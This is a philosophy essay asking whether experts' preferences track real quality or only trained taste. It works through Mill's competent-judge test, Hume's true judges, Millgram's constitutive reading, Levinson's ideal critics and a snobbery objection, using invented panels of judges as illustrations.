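# Do Expert Preferences Reveal Quality or Only Learned Taste?

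## Mill's test of competent judges

People who have spent years with wine, music or philosophy often agree that one thing in their field is better than another, while people without that experience cannot see the difference or do not care about it. The experts may agree because they have learned to notice a real difference in quality, or only because their training taught them to like the same things. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who acts on expert preferences, such as a prize committee, an editor choosing among manuscripts, or a company that trains an AI system on specialists' choices between its answers.

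The classic defence of the experienced judge comes from *Utilitarianism*, which the British philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) first published as magazine articles in 1861. As a utilitarian, Mill held that actions are right in so far as they tend to promote happiness, by which he meant pleasure and freedom from pain, the only things he thought desirable as ends. Critics called this a doctrine for swine. If pleasure is the only good, a pig seems as well off as a person with the same amount of pleasure, and better off than a person with less. Mill offered his defence in reply, because he wanted to reject this conclusion while still holding that pleasure is the only good.

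### Bentham's measure and Mill's addition

Mill inherited his utilitarianism from Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), who thought that pleasures have a measurable value. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham lists four things that affect a pleasure's value to the person who has it: its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Crisp (1997) points out that certainty and nearness matter to someone deciding what to do, but add nothing to the value of the pleasure itself. On the simplest version of Bentham's view, that value is the pleasure's intensity multiplied by its duration.

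Crisp illustrates the calculation with whisky. Suppose a minute of drinking an ordinary blend is worth one unit, and a fine single malt gives twice the intensity. Three minutes of the malt are then worth six units, and three minutes of the blend are worth three. But if taking the malt looks greedy to the host and causes four minutes of embarrassment, at minus one unit a minute, the malt nets only two units and the blend is the better choice.

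The calculation ignores the kind of pleasure, and Bentham accepted this cheerfully. He wrote that, prejudice apart, push-pin (a simple children's game) is of equal value with music and poetry, and that if it gives more pleasure, it is more valuable than either. The catalogue entry for *Bentham and the Arts* (2020) also quotes the second claim. The remark is better known in Mill's wording, "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry", which the editor of the Classical Utilitarianism Web Site's *The Rationale of Reward* notes is a charitable misquotation.

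Crisp's thought experiment shows why somebody might find Bentham's arithmetic intolerable. A soul in heaven must choose between two lives on earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, seventy-seven years of music, success and good company. The other is the life of an oyster, which consists of very mild sensual pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life contains H units of pleasure and each year as an oyster contains some tiny amount e, the oyster's life contains more pleasure once it lasts longer than H/e years, however small e is. A follower of Bentham should therefore choose a long enough oyster life, but many people think no oyster life, however long, could be better than Haydn's.

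Utilitarians before Mill ranked mental pleasures above bodily ones because they last longer, cost less and are safer, and so add up to more in practice. Mill thought they had proved their case, but he wanted to argue from what he called higher ground. He argued that because we judge everything else by quality as well as quantity, it would be absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone. He held that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others as pleasures, apart from any side benefits.

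Critics have long suspected that Mill cannot rank pleasures by quality and remain a hedonist, someone who holds that only pleasure is good in itself. If poetry is better because it contains more pleasure, then quality is just quantity; if it is better for some other reason, such as being noble, then pleasure is not the only good. Crisp defends Mill by saying that how pleasurable an experience is can depend on its nature as well as on its length and intensity. If asked why its nature should matter, Mill can reply that it just does, and Bentham can say no more about why intensity matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* objects that Mill allows that people prefer the higher pleasure even when they know it brings more discontent, which makes it hard to see in what sense that pleasure is more pleasurable. This is a real difficulty for Mill's claim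 to be a hedonist, but his method for finding out which pleasure is better might work even if he is not one.

### The conditions on a judge

Mill says there is "but one possible answer" to what makes one pleasure better than another, apart from its amount: the better pleasure is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer. *Higher and Lower Pleasures* (Gibbs, 1986) traces this idea to the ninth book of Plato's *Republic*, where the lover of wisdom is the authority on which life is most pleasant because only he has experienced every kind of pleasure. Mill's version has several conditions, which he scatters over a few pages.

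The most obvious condition is that a judge must know both pleasures, and Mill uses it to discount the pig's opinion. "It is better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied," he writes, and if the pig disagrees, that is because it knows only its own side of the question. The condition is harder to meet than he makes it sound, because human beings know what it is to eat and to lie in the sun, but none has lived as a pig.

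Besides having experienced both pleasures, Mill's judges must be "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying" them. Someone who has sat bored through a hundred concerts is well acquainted with music but is not a competent judge of its pleasures. Mill discounts people who have lost their taste for higher pleasures for the same reason. Crisp thinks Mill also needs to require that the judge has enjoyed each pleasure properly. His example is a reader who enjoys Hegel without understanding a word, because the book brings back memories of a beautiful lecturer who once taught it. That reader does feel pleasure, but it isn't evidence about the pleasure of reading Hegel.

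Few people may meet this condition. The philosopher Alan Ryan, whom Crisp quotes, suspected that a philosopher who is only a half-hearted sensualist cannot judge the attractions of debauchery, and that a sensualist flicking through Hume cannot judge those of philosophy. Crisp answers that many of the philosophers he knows also enjoy physical pleasures. His answer shows that such judges are possible, but not that they are equally capable of enjoying both kinds of pleasure, and Mill gives no way to measure this.

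Mill also wants the judges' preference to hold "irrespective of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it", and he later asks them to set aside consequences too. He needs both conditions because he is asking which pleasure is better as a pleasure. Someone may prefer visiting the sick to playing cards out of duty, or prefer a walk to a cigar for the sake of his health.

Mill also requires judges to have "habits of self-consciousness and self-observation". He mentions these habits only once, as an addition to a judge's opportunities for experience, but his test depends on them a good deal. The judge has to report on his or her own enjoyment, often from memory, and notice when it comes from something other than what is being judged, as it does with the lecturer and the Hegel. Mill does not explain how to check that a judge has these habits.

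Finally, the judges may disagree. Mill first calls for "all or almost all" of them to agree, but a page or two later he accepts a majority, whose judgment "must be admitted as final". He answers readers who find this high-handed by saying that there is no other way to settle even questions of quantity, since the only way to find out which of two pains is sharper is to ask people who have had both.

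A competent judge of two pleasures is someone who is acquainted with both and equally able to enjoy both. A decided preference is a marked preference for one of the two, shared by all, almost all or a majority of such judges when they set aside duty and consequences.

### Preferring a pleasure, and refusing to trade it

In what we can call the weak form of Mill's test, the judges simply prefer one pleasure to another, for example poetry to push-pin. Mill's next sentence introduces a much stronger form, in which they "would not resign it for any quantity" of the other pleasure, up to the most that their nature can take in. He concludes that the preferred pleasure is then so superior in quality that quantity is almost irrelevant.

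Scholars disagree about which form of the test is Mill's criterion of quality. Crisp reads him as holding the strong form, which allows Mill to reject the life of an oyster. On this reading, Crisp points out, someone who followed the judges' advice would read philosophy for as long as he could enjoy it properly and have a gin and tonic only when he was too tired to continue. Crisp thinks this is too extreme.

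Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism* (2016), argues that Mill never needed judges to refuse every trade. Mill says what we may conclude if they do, but he doesn't claim that they will whenever one pleasure is better than another. Later in the same chapter, Mill speaks of measuring quality against quantity, which would be odd if quality always outweighed quantity. Saunders compares a drinker who chooses a small glass of good wine over a large glass of worse wine. The choice shows that the drinker cares about quality, but not that he would turn down a cellar of the worse wine for a sip of the better one.

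Saunders's other example is Edmund Gettier, a philosopher famous almost entirely for one very short 1963 paper on the definition of knowledge. A hiring committee might reasonably prefer a candidate with far more papers that are slightly less good, but it would also reasonably prefer Gettier to someone with any number of papers at the level of a second-year undergraduate. So whether quality outweighs quantity depends on how large the difference in quality is.

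The textual case for the strong form is better than this suggests. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, notes that Mill promised one answer to the question about quality, so the two sentences ought to state a single criterion, with the strong sentence correcting the weak one. He also cites Mill's diary for 1854, where Mill writes that less of a higher kind of happiness "is preferable to more of a lower". But Beaumont takes "any quantity" to mean at most what a judge could enjoy in one lifetime, so Mill's sentence does not by itself settle the case of an oyster that lives for ever. Beaumont also thinks Mill is ranking the enjoyment of whole ways of living, such as a life with reading against a life without it. Preferring dessert to another chapter, within a life that contains both, is then consistent with Mill's view.

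Beaumont may well be right about what Mill believed, but the weak form is a much safer question to put to real judges. Nobody has experienced every quantity of push-pin, or even a lifetime of it alongside a lifetime of poetry. A judge who refuses all trades is therefore imagining most of what he refuses, although he was supposed to qualify by having experienced it.

### Whether the judges do prefer the higher pleasures

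Mill calls it an "unquestionable fact" that competent judges prefer the way of life that uses their higher faculties. He reports no survey and names no judges, but he observes that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, and no educated person an ignoramus, even if the fool were better satisfied with his lot.

Schaupp (2013), in *Books before Chocolate*, argues that Mill treats the claim that some pleasures are of higher quality as an empirical one, but that his evidence is inconclusive and leaves the claim unsupported. One problem is that people may refuse to become fools for reasons unrelated to quality. If an intelligent person can enjoy both books and chocolate, and a fool only chocolate, refusing the exchange might simply show a liking for variety. Most of us would probably also refuse to swap a life of books and chocolate for a very pleasant life of books alone, and we wouldn't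 take that as proof that chocolate is the higher pleasure.

Saunders accepts the point about variety and concludes that a fair test must ask the judge to choose between some amount of one pleasure and some amount of the other, not between both together and one alone. Mill's official statement of the test compares two pleasures in this way, but Saunders concedes that Mill's remarks about fools and ignoramuses depart from it.

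Saunders answers the main charge by arguing that Mill was not trying to prove that people prefer the higher pleasures, since his opponents already believed it. They complained that utilitarians could not account for the superiority of poetry over push-pin, and Mill granted that superiority in order to show that a utilitarian could account for it. Saunders compares this to Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion, in which she grants for the sake of argument that the foetus is a person, and nobody faults her for failing to prove it.

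This reading seems right about Mill's purpose, and it clears him of the charge of botching a proof. Mill could use a premise he shared with his Victorian critics to argue against them, but that premise doesn't help someone who wants to use the test because they don't know whether poetry is better than push-pin. That person must find competent judges and ask them. Saunders agrees that Mill would have insisted that only experience could show which pleasures are better.

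### Five judges

Suppose five people must each choose between an hour of reading poetry and an hour of push-pin, and that the two hours are equally intense as far as anyone can tell.

Anna chooses poetry over push-pin, but she has never played push-pin. Mill's test requires acquaintance with both, so her vote doesn't count, even though she gave the answer Mill expected.

Boris prefers push-pin to poetry. His school made him memorize many poems, but he never enjoyed any of them. Mill's test excludes his vote too, because he has experience of both pastimes but can enjoy only one.

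Clara enjoys both push-pin and poetry, and she chooses poetry. When questioned, she admits that she thinks games are a waste of a life and would be ashamed to pick one. Mill's wording excludes the feeling of obligation but doesn't disqualify Clara as a judge, so she may answer again with the shame set aside, and she then chooses push-pin.

Daniel and Edith enjoy both, have no views about the morality of games, and are careful observers of their own enjoyment. Both choose poetry.

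The first vote was four to one for poetry, and among competent judges it is two to one. That is hardly "almost all", but it is a majority, so under Mill's later clause poetry is the better pleasure and the verdict is final. The strong form of the test gives a different result, because Daniel would not give up his poetry for any amount of push-pin, but Edith would trade an hour of hers for a month of afternoons at the game. On Saunders's reading, the panel has still found a modest difference in quality, while on Beaumont's it has found none.

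### Tracking and learned taste

Daniel and Edith, the two judges who carried the vote, studied literature at the same university under the same tutor, who was warm when they admired the poems he admired and cool when they did not. Clara studied elsewhere. Mill's conditions don't disqualify Daniel or Edith, because they know both pleasures, enjoy both, and feel no duty to prefer either. But we still don't know whether they chose poetry because it is better or because of the tutor.

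To put the question exactly, call a ranking of things as better or worse in themselves, apart from their amount, price, prestige or effects, a quality ordering. A preference tracks quality if it would have been different had the quality been different. A learned taste is a preference that comes from training, exposure or social reward and would have formed whatever the quality of its object. (To speak of tracking is to assume that the quality is there before anyone prefers it. Some readers of Mill think instead that the judges' preference is what makes a pleasure better.)

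Two hypothetical changes help separate learned taste from a preference that tracks quality. In the first, the tutor teaches doggerel instead of good poems, with the same devotion and the same praise. If Daniel and Edith would have come to love the doggerel just as much, their taste is learned, but if they would have found it thin and preferred push-pin, their preference tracks something in the poems. In the second, the poems stay the same, but Daniel and Edith spend years training mainly in push-pin, with some poetry. If that change alone would have reversed their preference while leaving both of them competent by Mill's standards, then his conditions are not enough to pick out the judges whose preferences track quality.

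A preference produced by training may still track quality. A piano tuner can hear that a string is slightly flat only because of years of practice, but would have judged the string in tune if it had been, so the judgment still depends on the string. We can check the tuner's judgment with a tuning fork, but poetry has no comparable standard for checking its judges.

An expert's preferences can reflect quality in some comparisons and only training in others. Edith might reliably notice clumsy metre and padded lines no matter who had taught her, but believe that sonnets are better than ballads only because of her tutor. A panel of people like Edith would then be good evidence on some comparisons and no evidence on others, and its members might feel equally sure about both.

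## Does the judges' preference reveal quality or create it?

Edith can be mistaken in believing that sonnets are better than ballads only if there is a fact about which is better. Mill can be read in two ways here. On the evidential reading, judges' preferences are evidence of a quality that exists independently of them, as a thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature. On the constitutive reading, a pleasure is better because competent judges prefer it, as a candidate wins an election because of the votes. A single judge can still disagree with the others, but the judges as a body cannot be wrong, because there is no fact about quality apart from their preference.

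### What Mill wrote

Both sides can quote Mill. He asks "what makes one pleasure more valuable than another", and his only answer is the judges' preference. Taken literally, this means that their preference makes the pleasure more valuable. He also writes that "there can be no appeal" from their verdict, and that there is "no other tribunal" even for questions of quantity.

Elsewhere Mill's wording better suits the view that the judges' preference is evidence of quality. He calls their preference the "test" of quality. When they refuse to trade a pleasure for any amount of another, he says only that we are "justified in ascribing" a superior quality to it. And when he discusses people who give in to temptation, he allows that they may choose the lower pleasure with "a full appreciation of the intrinsic superiority of the higher", which suggests that people recognize a superiority the pleasure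 already has. Saunders adds that when Mill speaks of judges "determining" or "deciding" which pleasure is better, the verbs fit either view, since we also speak of determining a fact that already existed.

Mill compares judging pleasures with finding out which of two pains is sharper, which favours the view that the judges' preference is evidence of quality. A dentist might ask a hundred patients whether the drill hurt more than the abscess and accept the majority's answer, but their answers don't change how much either one hurt. If we settle the quality of pleasures in the same way, it should also exist before the judges state their preference.

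### Millgram's infallible judges

The philosopher Elijah Millgram holds the constitutive reading, based on Mill's view of practical reasoning. In *Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility*, Millgram (2000) interprets Mill as an instrumentalist, someone who thinks that all reasoning about what to do consists in finding means to ends. A woman might say that she is saving money to buy a piano, and that she wants the piano so that she can play. Eventually she reaches something she wants for its own sake, and can give no further reason except that she wants it. At that point, on Millgram's interpretation, "desirable" can only mean "desired", so our desires create value rather than respond to value we have already seen.

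This simple view has trouble explaining why people are sometimes disappointed by what they wanted, and why they sometimes want things they cannot have together. Millgram thinks Mill uses the competent judges to deal with both problems. When two desires conflict, the preference of most people who have had both things decides between them. People who bought a piano and never played it can correct those who still want one.

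Millgram calls Mill's judges infallible and compares them to judges in a court of law, whose verdict constitutes the legal fact. On this account they differ from witnesses, who might all be wrong even if they are very reliable.

The comparison is good, but it can also support the other side. A final verdict makes a man legally guilty of theft and leaves him no appeal, but it doesn't make it true that he took the money. Mill may have meant only that the judges are the last court we have, so nobody is in a better position to overrule them. That would be enough to answer readers who found it high-handed to give the majority the last word.

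Miller (2004), in *On Millgram on Mill*, replies that Mill was not an instrumentalist and that Millgram's reconstruction of Mill's proof does not succeed. If Miller is right, Millgram loses his main reason for thinking that Mill had to build value out of preferences. He could still cite Mill's remarks about finality, but these are compatible with judges who can make mistakes.

### The car dealer's own car

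Hauskeller (2011), in *No Philosophy for Swine*, argues against the constitutive reading with the example of a car dealer. If you know nothing about cars, you might not trust what the dealer says, but you might still find a decent car by looking at what he drives himself. You would assume that he drives it because it is the better car, not that his preference makes it better. Hauskeller argues that the same must hold for pleasures. If experienced people consistently prefer one pleasure to another, something in the pleasures must explain this.

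Saunders agrees that we ordinarily think good judges reveal quality rather than create it. Crisp has to accept that view if he defends Mill by saying that a pleasure's own nature can make it more valuable, since the judges then have something to discover.

But Hauskeller also uses the example against Mill. We can say what makes a car better, for instance that it lasts longer or is safer, but Mill never says what makes an intellectual pleasure better than a bodily one. Hauskeller concludes that Mill's "quality" is a mere placeholder. He compares this to the doctor in Molière who, when asked why opium puts people to sleep, answers that it has a sleep-making power.

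The evidential reading has a real problem. We can check a dealer's taste in cars against repair bills, but if we do not know what the quality of a pleasure is, we do not know what to check the judges against. Someone who holds the constitutive reading avoids this problem, because for him quality is just what the judges prefer. But he can no longer explain their preference by saying that the pleasure is better, since that would mean only that they prefer it because they prefer it.

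Mill does say a little about why the judges prefer what they do. Saunders points out that he attributes it to pride or a "sense of dignity", so we may choose poetry over a childish game because we think it nobler. David Brink, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Mill, goes further and concludes from the same passage that the judges take pleasure in using their higher faculties because they see that doing so is valuable, so the value cannot come from the pleasure. On this interpretation the judges respond to value that is already there, as the evidential reading requires, but it is no longer clear that Mill is a hedonist. A sense of dignity is also hard to tell apart from Clara's shame at choosing a game, which she had to set aside before her vote could count.

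Mill's text somewhat better supports the evidential reading, on which the judges' preference reveals quality. He needs that reading to treat the preference for poetry as a discovery about poetry, but it leaves him without an account of what the judges discover.

### If every judge were retrained

If the judges' preference is evidence of quality, anyone who relies on it needs some way to check the judges, but if their preference creates quality, much depends on who counts as a judge.

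Suppose that over twenty years every competent judge of poetry and push-pin goes through new training. None of them forgets any poems or stops enjoying them, so they all still meet Mill's conditions. Before the training nine in ten preferred poetry, and afterwards nine in ten prefer push-pin, though neither the poems nor the game has changed.

Someone who holds the evidential reading must say that poetry and push-pin are as good as they ever were, so the judges cannot have been right both times. They may have been wrong until the training taught them to appreciate push-pin, or right until it spoiled their taste. Or perhaps neither pleasure was ever better, and both majorities expressed only a learned taste. We can't tell which of these happened from the preferences alone, so we would have to look at the training. If the judges can now see fine points of play that they used to miss, and still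 hear everything they used to hear in the poems, the change looks like a discovery. If the training consisted of applause whenever they praised push-pin, it looks like learned taste.

On the simplest version of the constitutive reading, nobody made a mistake. Poetry was better twenty years ago, and the training has since made push-pin the better of the two.

Millgram argues that Mill has no principled reason to consult only the living, so competent judges of the past and future also get a vote. Suppose that 1,000 judges live and die before the training begins, and that they prefer poetry by 900 to 100. Another 2,000 grow up under the new training and prefer push-pin by 1,800 to 200. Push-pin wins by 1,900 to 1,100, so it is the better pleasure. On this view, it was already better when nine in ten judges preferred poetry, because the later votes count too.

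Millgram accepts this sort of consequence and thinks Mill's proof of utilitarianism depends on it. Mill expected education and public opinion to produce generations who prefer the general happiness to their own. On Millgram's interpretation, the votes of those future people make the general happiness desirable for everyone. If an asteroid ended human history before they were born, then utilitarianism would be false. Millgram doubts that such indoctrination works, and he thinks it failed when it was tried on a large scale in the twentieth century. His interpretation makes value depend on what people come to prefer, but he does not take this as a sign that he has misread Mill.

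A defender of the constitutive reading could try to avoid the reversal by disqualifying the retrained judges, but he would need a reason. He cannot cite their preference for push-pin as evidence that they have lost their taste, because on his view push-pin is worse only if competent judges prefer poetry, and he has not yet settled who is competent. He could say that the training was manipulative, but then he must explain how manipulation differs from education. The old judges learned to love poetry from teachers who praised it, and their training would have to count as education by the same standard.

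He could also say that "better" means preferred by competent judges as they are today. Poetry would then still rank highest after the retraining. But the retrained judges could define "better" by their own preferences, and he has given no reason to favor one group's preferences over the other's.

Millgram warns that if we pick only judges whose judgment we think sound, our own views about what is good will determine who is on the panel, and its verdicts will repeat those views. He thinks this is why Mill usually requires only experience, and he suspects that Mill's one mention of habits of self-observation was a slip. But Mill also requires judges to be equally able to appreciate and enjoy both pleasures, which demands much more than experience.

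Most people would probably say that the training changed the judges but not the quality of the poems. That counts against the constitutive view as an account of quality, whatever Mill believed. The view also implies that a prize committee could improve the novels on its shortlist by retraining its judges, which would be odd.

### Hume's true judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume faced a similar problem about a century before Mill. His 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* starts from two beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that beauty "is no quality in things themselves" and exists only in the mind of the person who contemplates them. If so, every person's feeling seems as right as anyone else's. The other is that some comparisons are not open to serious dispute. Hume thinks that saying the minor poet John Ogilby equals Milton is like saying a molehill is as high as the mountain on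 Tenerife.

Hume tries to keep both beliefs by arguing that some people are better placed than others to have the feeling. He says a true judge has five traits, and he describes what goes wrong when each is missing. Without delicacy, the critic notices only the coarse and obvious qualities of a work. Without practice, his impressions are confused, as they are for most of us on a first reading. A critic who has made no comparisons will admire a crude painting for its bright colours, because he has seen nothing better. Prejudice leads him to judge a speech by the standards of his own country when the orator was addressing another, or to praise a book because the author is his friend. Without good sense, he cannot see how the parts of a work fit together or whether they serve its purpose.

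Few people have all five marks, but Hume says the standard of taste is "the joint verdict of such, wherever they are to be found." This can be read in the same two ways as Mill's test, because a standard can either measure quality or define it.

Hume asks more of a judge than Mill does. He wants a judge to consider only the work, so he would have grounds to question Daniel and Edith, who shared a tutor, which Mill's conditions allow. Hume's requirement might not help much in practice, since a taste that began as a wish to please a teacher can remain after the wish is gone and feel like any other taste.

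Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask that is supposed to be excellent. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key with a leather thong tied to it turns up at the bottom.

The kinsmen were clearly responding to something in the wine when they remarked on leather and iron. They didn't know about the key when they drank, and without it there would presumably have been no such taste to notice. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as delicate if nobody had ever emptied the cask, although it would have been harder to convince the people who laughed. This fits the evidential reading well, because it separates being right from being able to prove it.

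But the key shows only that the kinsmen could detect leather, not that the taste of leather makes wine worse or that the rest of the wine was good. Someone with the same palate might have enjoyed the leather. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) makes a related point about the arts. Taste there involves noticing what is in a work and then responding with pleasure or dislike, so a test of noticing cannot by itself show that a person has good taste.

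For poems, Hume thinks that general rules, drawn from observing what has pleased people in many countries and ages, can serve the same purpose as the key. If a bad critic accepts a rule in an obvious case, we can show him that it also applies to a subtler passage where he felt nothing, and he should then admit that the fault is his. But the rules must fit what pleases people. Hume says that the Italian poet Ariosto pleases readers by his clear and forceful expression, despite his improbable stories. If the improbable stories were what pleased readers, Hume would give up the rule against them.

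### The charge of circularity

Hume asks where we can find true judges and how we can tell them from pretenders, and he admits that the questions are embarrassing. He answers that they are questions of fact, which people can argue about as they do other facts. Hume's critics have long replied that he cannot answer them without circular reasoning. In a version by the philosopher Peter Kivy, which Windsor quotes, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with Hume's five marks, and critics with the five marks are those who approve good works.

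Kivy thinks the circle is only partial. We can find out whether people have good sense or are free from prejudice by watching how they reason about other things. Practice and comparison remain circular, because a critic must practise on good works and compare them with worse ones, so someone must first judge which works are good. Kivy thinks delicacy escapes the circle, as good sense and freedom from prejudice do. Windsor disagrees, because Hume describes delicacy as a quick and acute perception of beauty and deformity, and we cannot tell who perceives beauty acutely until we know what is beautiful.

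Another reply, by Jeffrey Wieand, is that the circle affects only our ability to identify the judges. True judges might exist, and their verdicts might make some things beautiful, even if we had no way to find them. Windsor grants that this is possible but thinks it doesn't help Hume, because it leaves us with no reason to believe that there is a standard. Wieand's reply would also do little to help an editor choose among manuscripts.

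Windsor's own answer is that Hume can identify good works without asking the judges. Some works have kept pleasing people through great changes of government, religion and language. Hume's example is Homer, whom readers admired in ancient Athens and still admired in the Paris and London of Hume's day. On Windsor's interpretation, Hume draws his rules of art from works that have passed this test of time, and can then use the rules to find out which critics have delicate taste. Those critics can go on to judge works too new for that test.

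Survival is useful evidence of quality because it rules out many other explanations for a work's success. A powerful patron may make a bad poet fashionable, and jealous rivals may make a good one unfashionable, but patrons and rivals die. If a poem pleases readers who never met the poet's friends and do not share his religion, neither friendship nor religion can be the reason. Similarly, their tutor's influence can explain why Daniel and Edith love a poem, but not why strangers loved it five hundred years earlier.

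Hume's essay pairs John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison, as it does Ogilby with Milton, as writers so unequal that nobody could seriously prefer Bunyan. Many readers since have preferred him, and *The Pilgrim's Progress* has stayed far more widely read than Addison's essays. If survival is the test, it has shown that a well-read and confident critic was wrong, as an independent check should be able to do.

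The check is not fully independent, though. The Londoners who admired Homer in Hume's day had often learned Greek from schoolmasters who admired Homer, and those schoolmasters had teachers of their own. Teaching can pass on a learned taste for centuries. Hume describes something similar when he says that people of delicate taste gain influence over others, and that every convert to a real poet causes some new conversion. He means this as encouragement, but if critics help decide which works last, then a work's lasting reputation is partly a result of critics' own earlier judgments.

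The test of time is strongest when a work wins readers who were never taught to like it, such as readers in a country with a separate literary tradition. But the test takes a very long time. We can check juries' records to see whether they can anticipate its results.

### Why care what ideal critics enjoy?

Even if we can find the true judges, someone else might ask why their enjoyment should matter to him. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson, who calls them ideal critics, thinks this is the real problem with Hume's essay. A man who is perfectly happy with detective stories might find Henry James dull. He may accept that ideal critics get more from James, but he is not one of them, so he may still see no reason to change what he reads.

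Millgram notices the same difficulty in Mill. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill asks us to follow the majority of experienced people, but in *On Liberty* he insists that people take pleasure in different things, and that other people's experience may be a poor guide for someone of unusual character.

Riggle (2013) outlines Levinson's answer in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*. For Levinson, a work's aesthetic value lies in its capacity to give ideal critics experiences that are rewarding in themselves. Ideal critics are people who can fully appreciate masterpieces, which are works that have stood the test of time. These critics can enjoy everything there is to enjoy in art, and for the right reasons. So the man with the detective stories has a reason to care, because the critics' pleasures are better than his and he could come to have them too. According to Riggle, Levinson prefers to say that the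 critics' preferences track value rather than create it.

This is a good answer for someone who wants more from books than he is getting. It gives him a reason to try Henry James, much as a friend's enthusiasm for a restaurant gives him a reason to eat there. The answer is weaker if he is content, or if the necessary training would take years. He also has to take on trust that the rewards are greater, because the people who tell him so have already been through the training.

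In a later paper, Levinson raises the worry about his own ideal that Riggle discusses. If all ideal critics prefer the same works, then people who improve their taste will become more and more alike. Levinson thinks our preferences in art help make us who we are. He calls the whole set of a person's preferences an aesthetic personality, and he does not want us to have to give it up to have good taste.

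Levinson replies that perfect critics could still differ. They would have reached their taste by different routes, they would experience the same painting differently, and they could have different favourites among works they agree are equally good. Riggle finds this unconvincing. Levinson defines an aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, so it doesn't include a critic's past or what it feels like for him to look at a painting. One critic may want to look at Warhol today while another would rather see Motherwell, but Riggle doubts that we can learn much about who they are from such passing choices.

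Riggle also questions whether the worry threatens the ideal. Perhaps the ideal for a thinker is to believe only truths. Somebody might have a practical reason to keep a comforting false belief, but that would not show that the ideal was wrong. Similarly, we may have good reasons to keep our odd tastes even if the critics are right about which works are best. If Riggle is right, whether a preference is evidence of quality is a separate question from whether other people should adopt it.

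Levinson's remark about equally good works implies a limit on what we can learn about quality from experts' choices. When a perfect critic chooses between two works of equal value, we learn something about the critic and nothing about which work is better. Hume makes a similar allowance. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks he is not at fault at any age, because no standard could decide between such preferences. Any collection of experts' choices will include some of this kind, and they look the same as the others.

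### Quality as a power to please

Hume's essay also suggests a position between the two readings. He says that although beauty belongs to our feelings, nature has fitted certain qualities in objects to produce those feelings. On a dispositional account, a poem's quality is its tendency to please suitably placed judges when they read it. Sugar is soluble even in a dry tin, because it would dissolve in water. Likewise, a poem in a locked drawer could be good, because it would please such judges if they read it.

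This view takes something from both readings of Mill. As on the constitutive reading, we cannot say what quality is without mentioning judges. But the judges' actual preferences are only evidence of the disposition, and they can mislead us if the judges were tired or prejudiced when they read the poem. Every actual judge could be wrong if none of them was suitably placed.

Hume compares beauty to colour. He says that we call the colour an object appears to have in daylight, to a healthy eye, its true colour, even if colour exists only in our senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* reports that Kivy reads Hume's view of beauty this way, and that other scholars have resisted the comparison. A critic who calls a novel beautiful is recommending it, but someone who says that ice is cold isn't recommending ice. A dispositional account therefore doesn't answer Levinson's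 question by itself. Even if the man with the detective stories accepts that Henry James has the power to please certain readers, he still needs a reason to want to be one of them.

We must define "suitably placed" without mentioning good taste or good works. If it meant "placed so as to like what is good", we would be back in Kivy's circle. This is fairly easy to avoid with colour. We can find out who has normal vision by asking people to sort samples that colour-blind people confuse, without first deciding which samples are really red. For poetry, we could ask whether a reader can spot a missing beat in an unsigned poem, knows the verse of several languages, and has nothing to gain from the verdict. We can apply these tests without assuming that any poem is better than another.

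These tests may still not be enough. Suppose both the old and the retrained panels pass all of them. Then poetry is disposed to please judges with the old training more than push-pin is, and the reverse is true for judges with the new training. Both dispositions were there all along, so the retraining did not change the quality of anything. But we have no reason to call one disposition quality and the other a learned taste.

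One remedy is to add the condition that a preference counts only if suitably placed judges would have it after any training that left their abilities intact. This condition isn't circular, because it can be stated without referring to good works. Edith's dislike of clumsy metre might well meet it, but her preference for sonnets over ballads would not, because it depends on her tutor. The preference for poetry over push-pin would also fail if judges could be retrained as described, and poetry would then be neither better nor worse than push-pin on this version of the account. Anyone who can't believe this would have to show that good judges could not be retrained in this way, or explain what was wrong with the training.

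## The snobbery objection

Clara could set aside her shame at choosing a game because she knew she felt it. Suppose she had instead felt satisfaction at being the sort of person who reads poetry, and had mistaken that for enjoyment of the poems. She would have met all of Mill's conditions and voted for poetry, even though part of her enjoyment came from how she saw herself.

According to the snobbery objection, many experts are like this second Clara. They prefer what brings them status and mistake this for appreciation. We can set the objection out as an argument:

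1. People gain status by having expert preferences, and they enjoy having it.
2. They cannot reliably tell this enjoyment from enjoyment of the thing itself.
3. So an expert might have had the same preference even if the thing had been worse.
4. So the expert's preference is poor evidence that the thing is good.

Step 3 follows only with the further premise that things can be prestigious without being good. If only good poems became prestigious, a reader who cared only about prestige would still end up with good poems. He would have ignored any of them had it been worse, because it would not have become prestigious, so his preference would track quality indirectly.

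### Pride and dignity

Mill comes close to granting the first premise. He says we may explain as we please why people with higher faculties refuse to sink into what they feel is "a lower grade of existence". He suggests pride, the love of liberty, the love of power and the love of excitement, and says the last two really do contribute. But he thinks the best name for the motive is "a sense of dignity".

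Mill's remark about pride concedes less than it seems to. He is explaining why nobody would agree to become a fool or a pig. A proud woman might refuse that and still happily spend an hour at push-pin, so her pride need not affect her choice between that and an hour of poetry. But if pride explains the refusal, Mill can't use the refusal as evidence that poetry is the better pleasure.

Dignity also differs from status, since a castaway with nobody to impress would presumably still refuse to become a pig. Mill thinks that everyone has a sense of dignity in some form, roughly in proportion to their higher faculties, and that it is an essential part of happiness for those in whom it is strong. On this view, someone who reads poetry out of dignity is responding to how much of her mind the poetry uses.

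To test this, suppose everyone Edith respects came to see push-pin as the serious pursuit and poetry as a pastime for children. If her sense of dignity moved to push-pin, it was only status she had absorbed from other people. If it stayed with poetry, Mill was right to distinguish it from the less admirable kinds of pride. He gives no reason to expect one result rather than the other.

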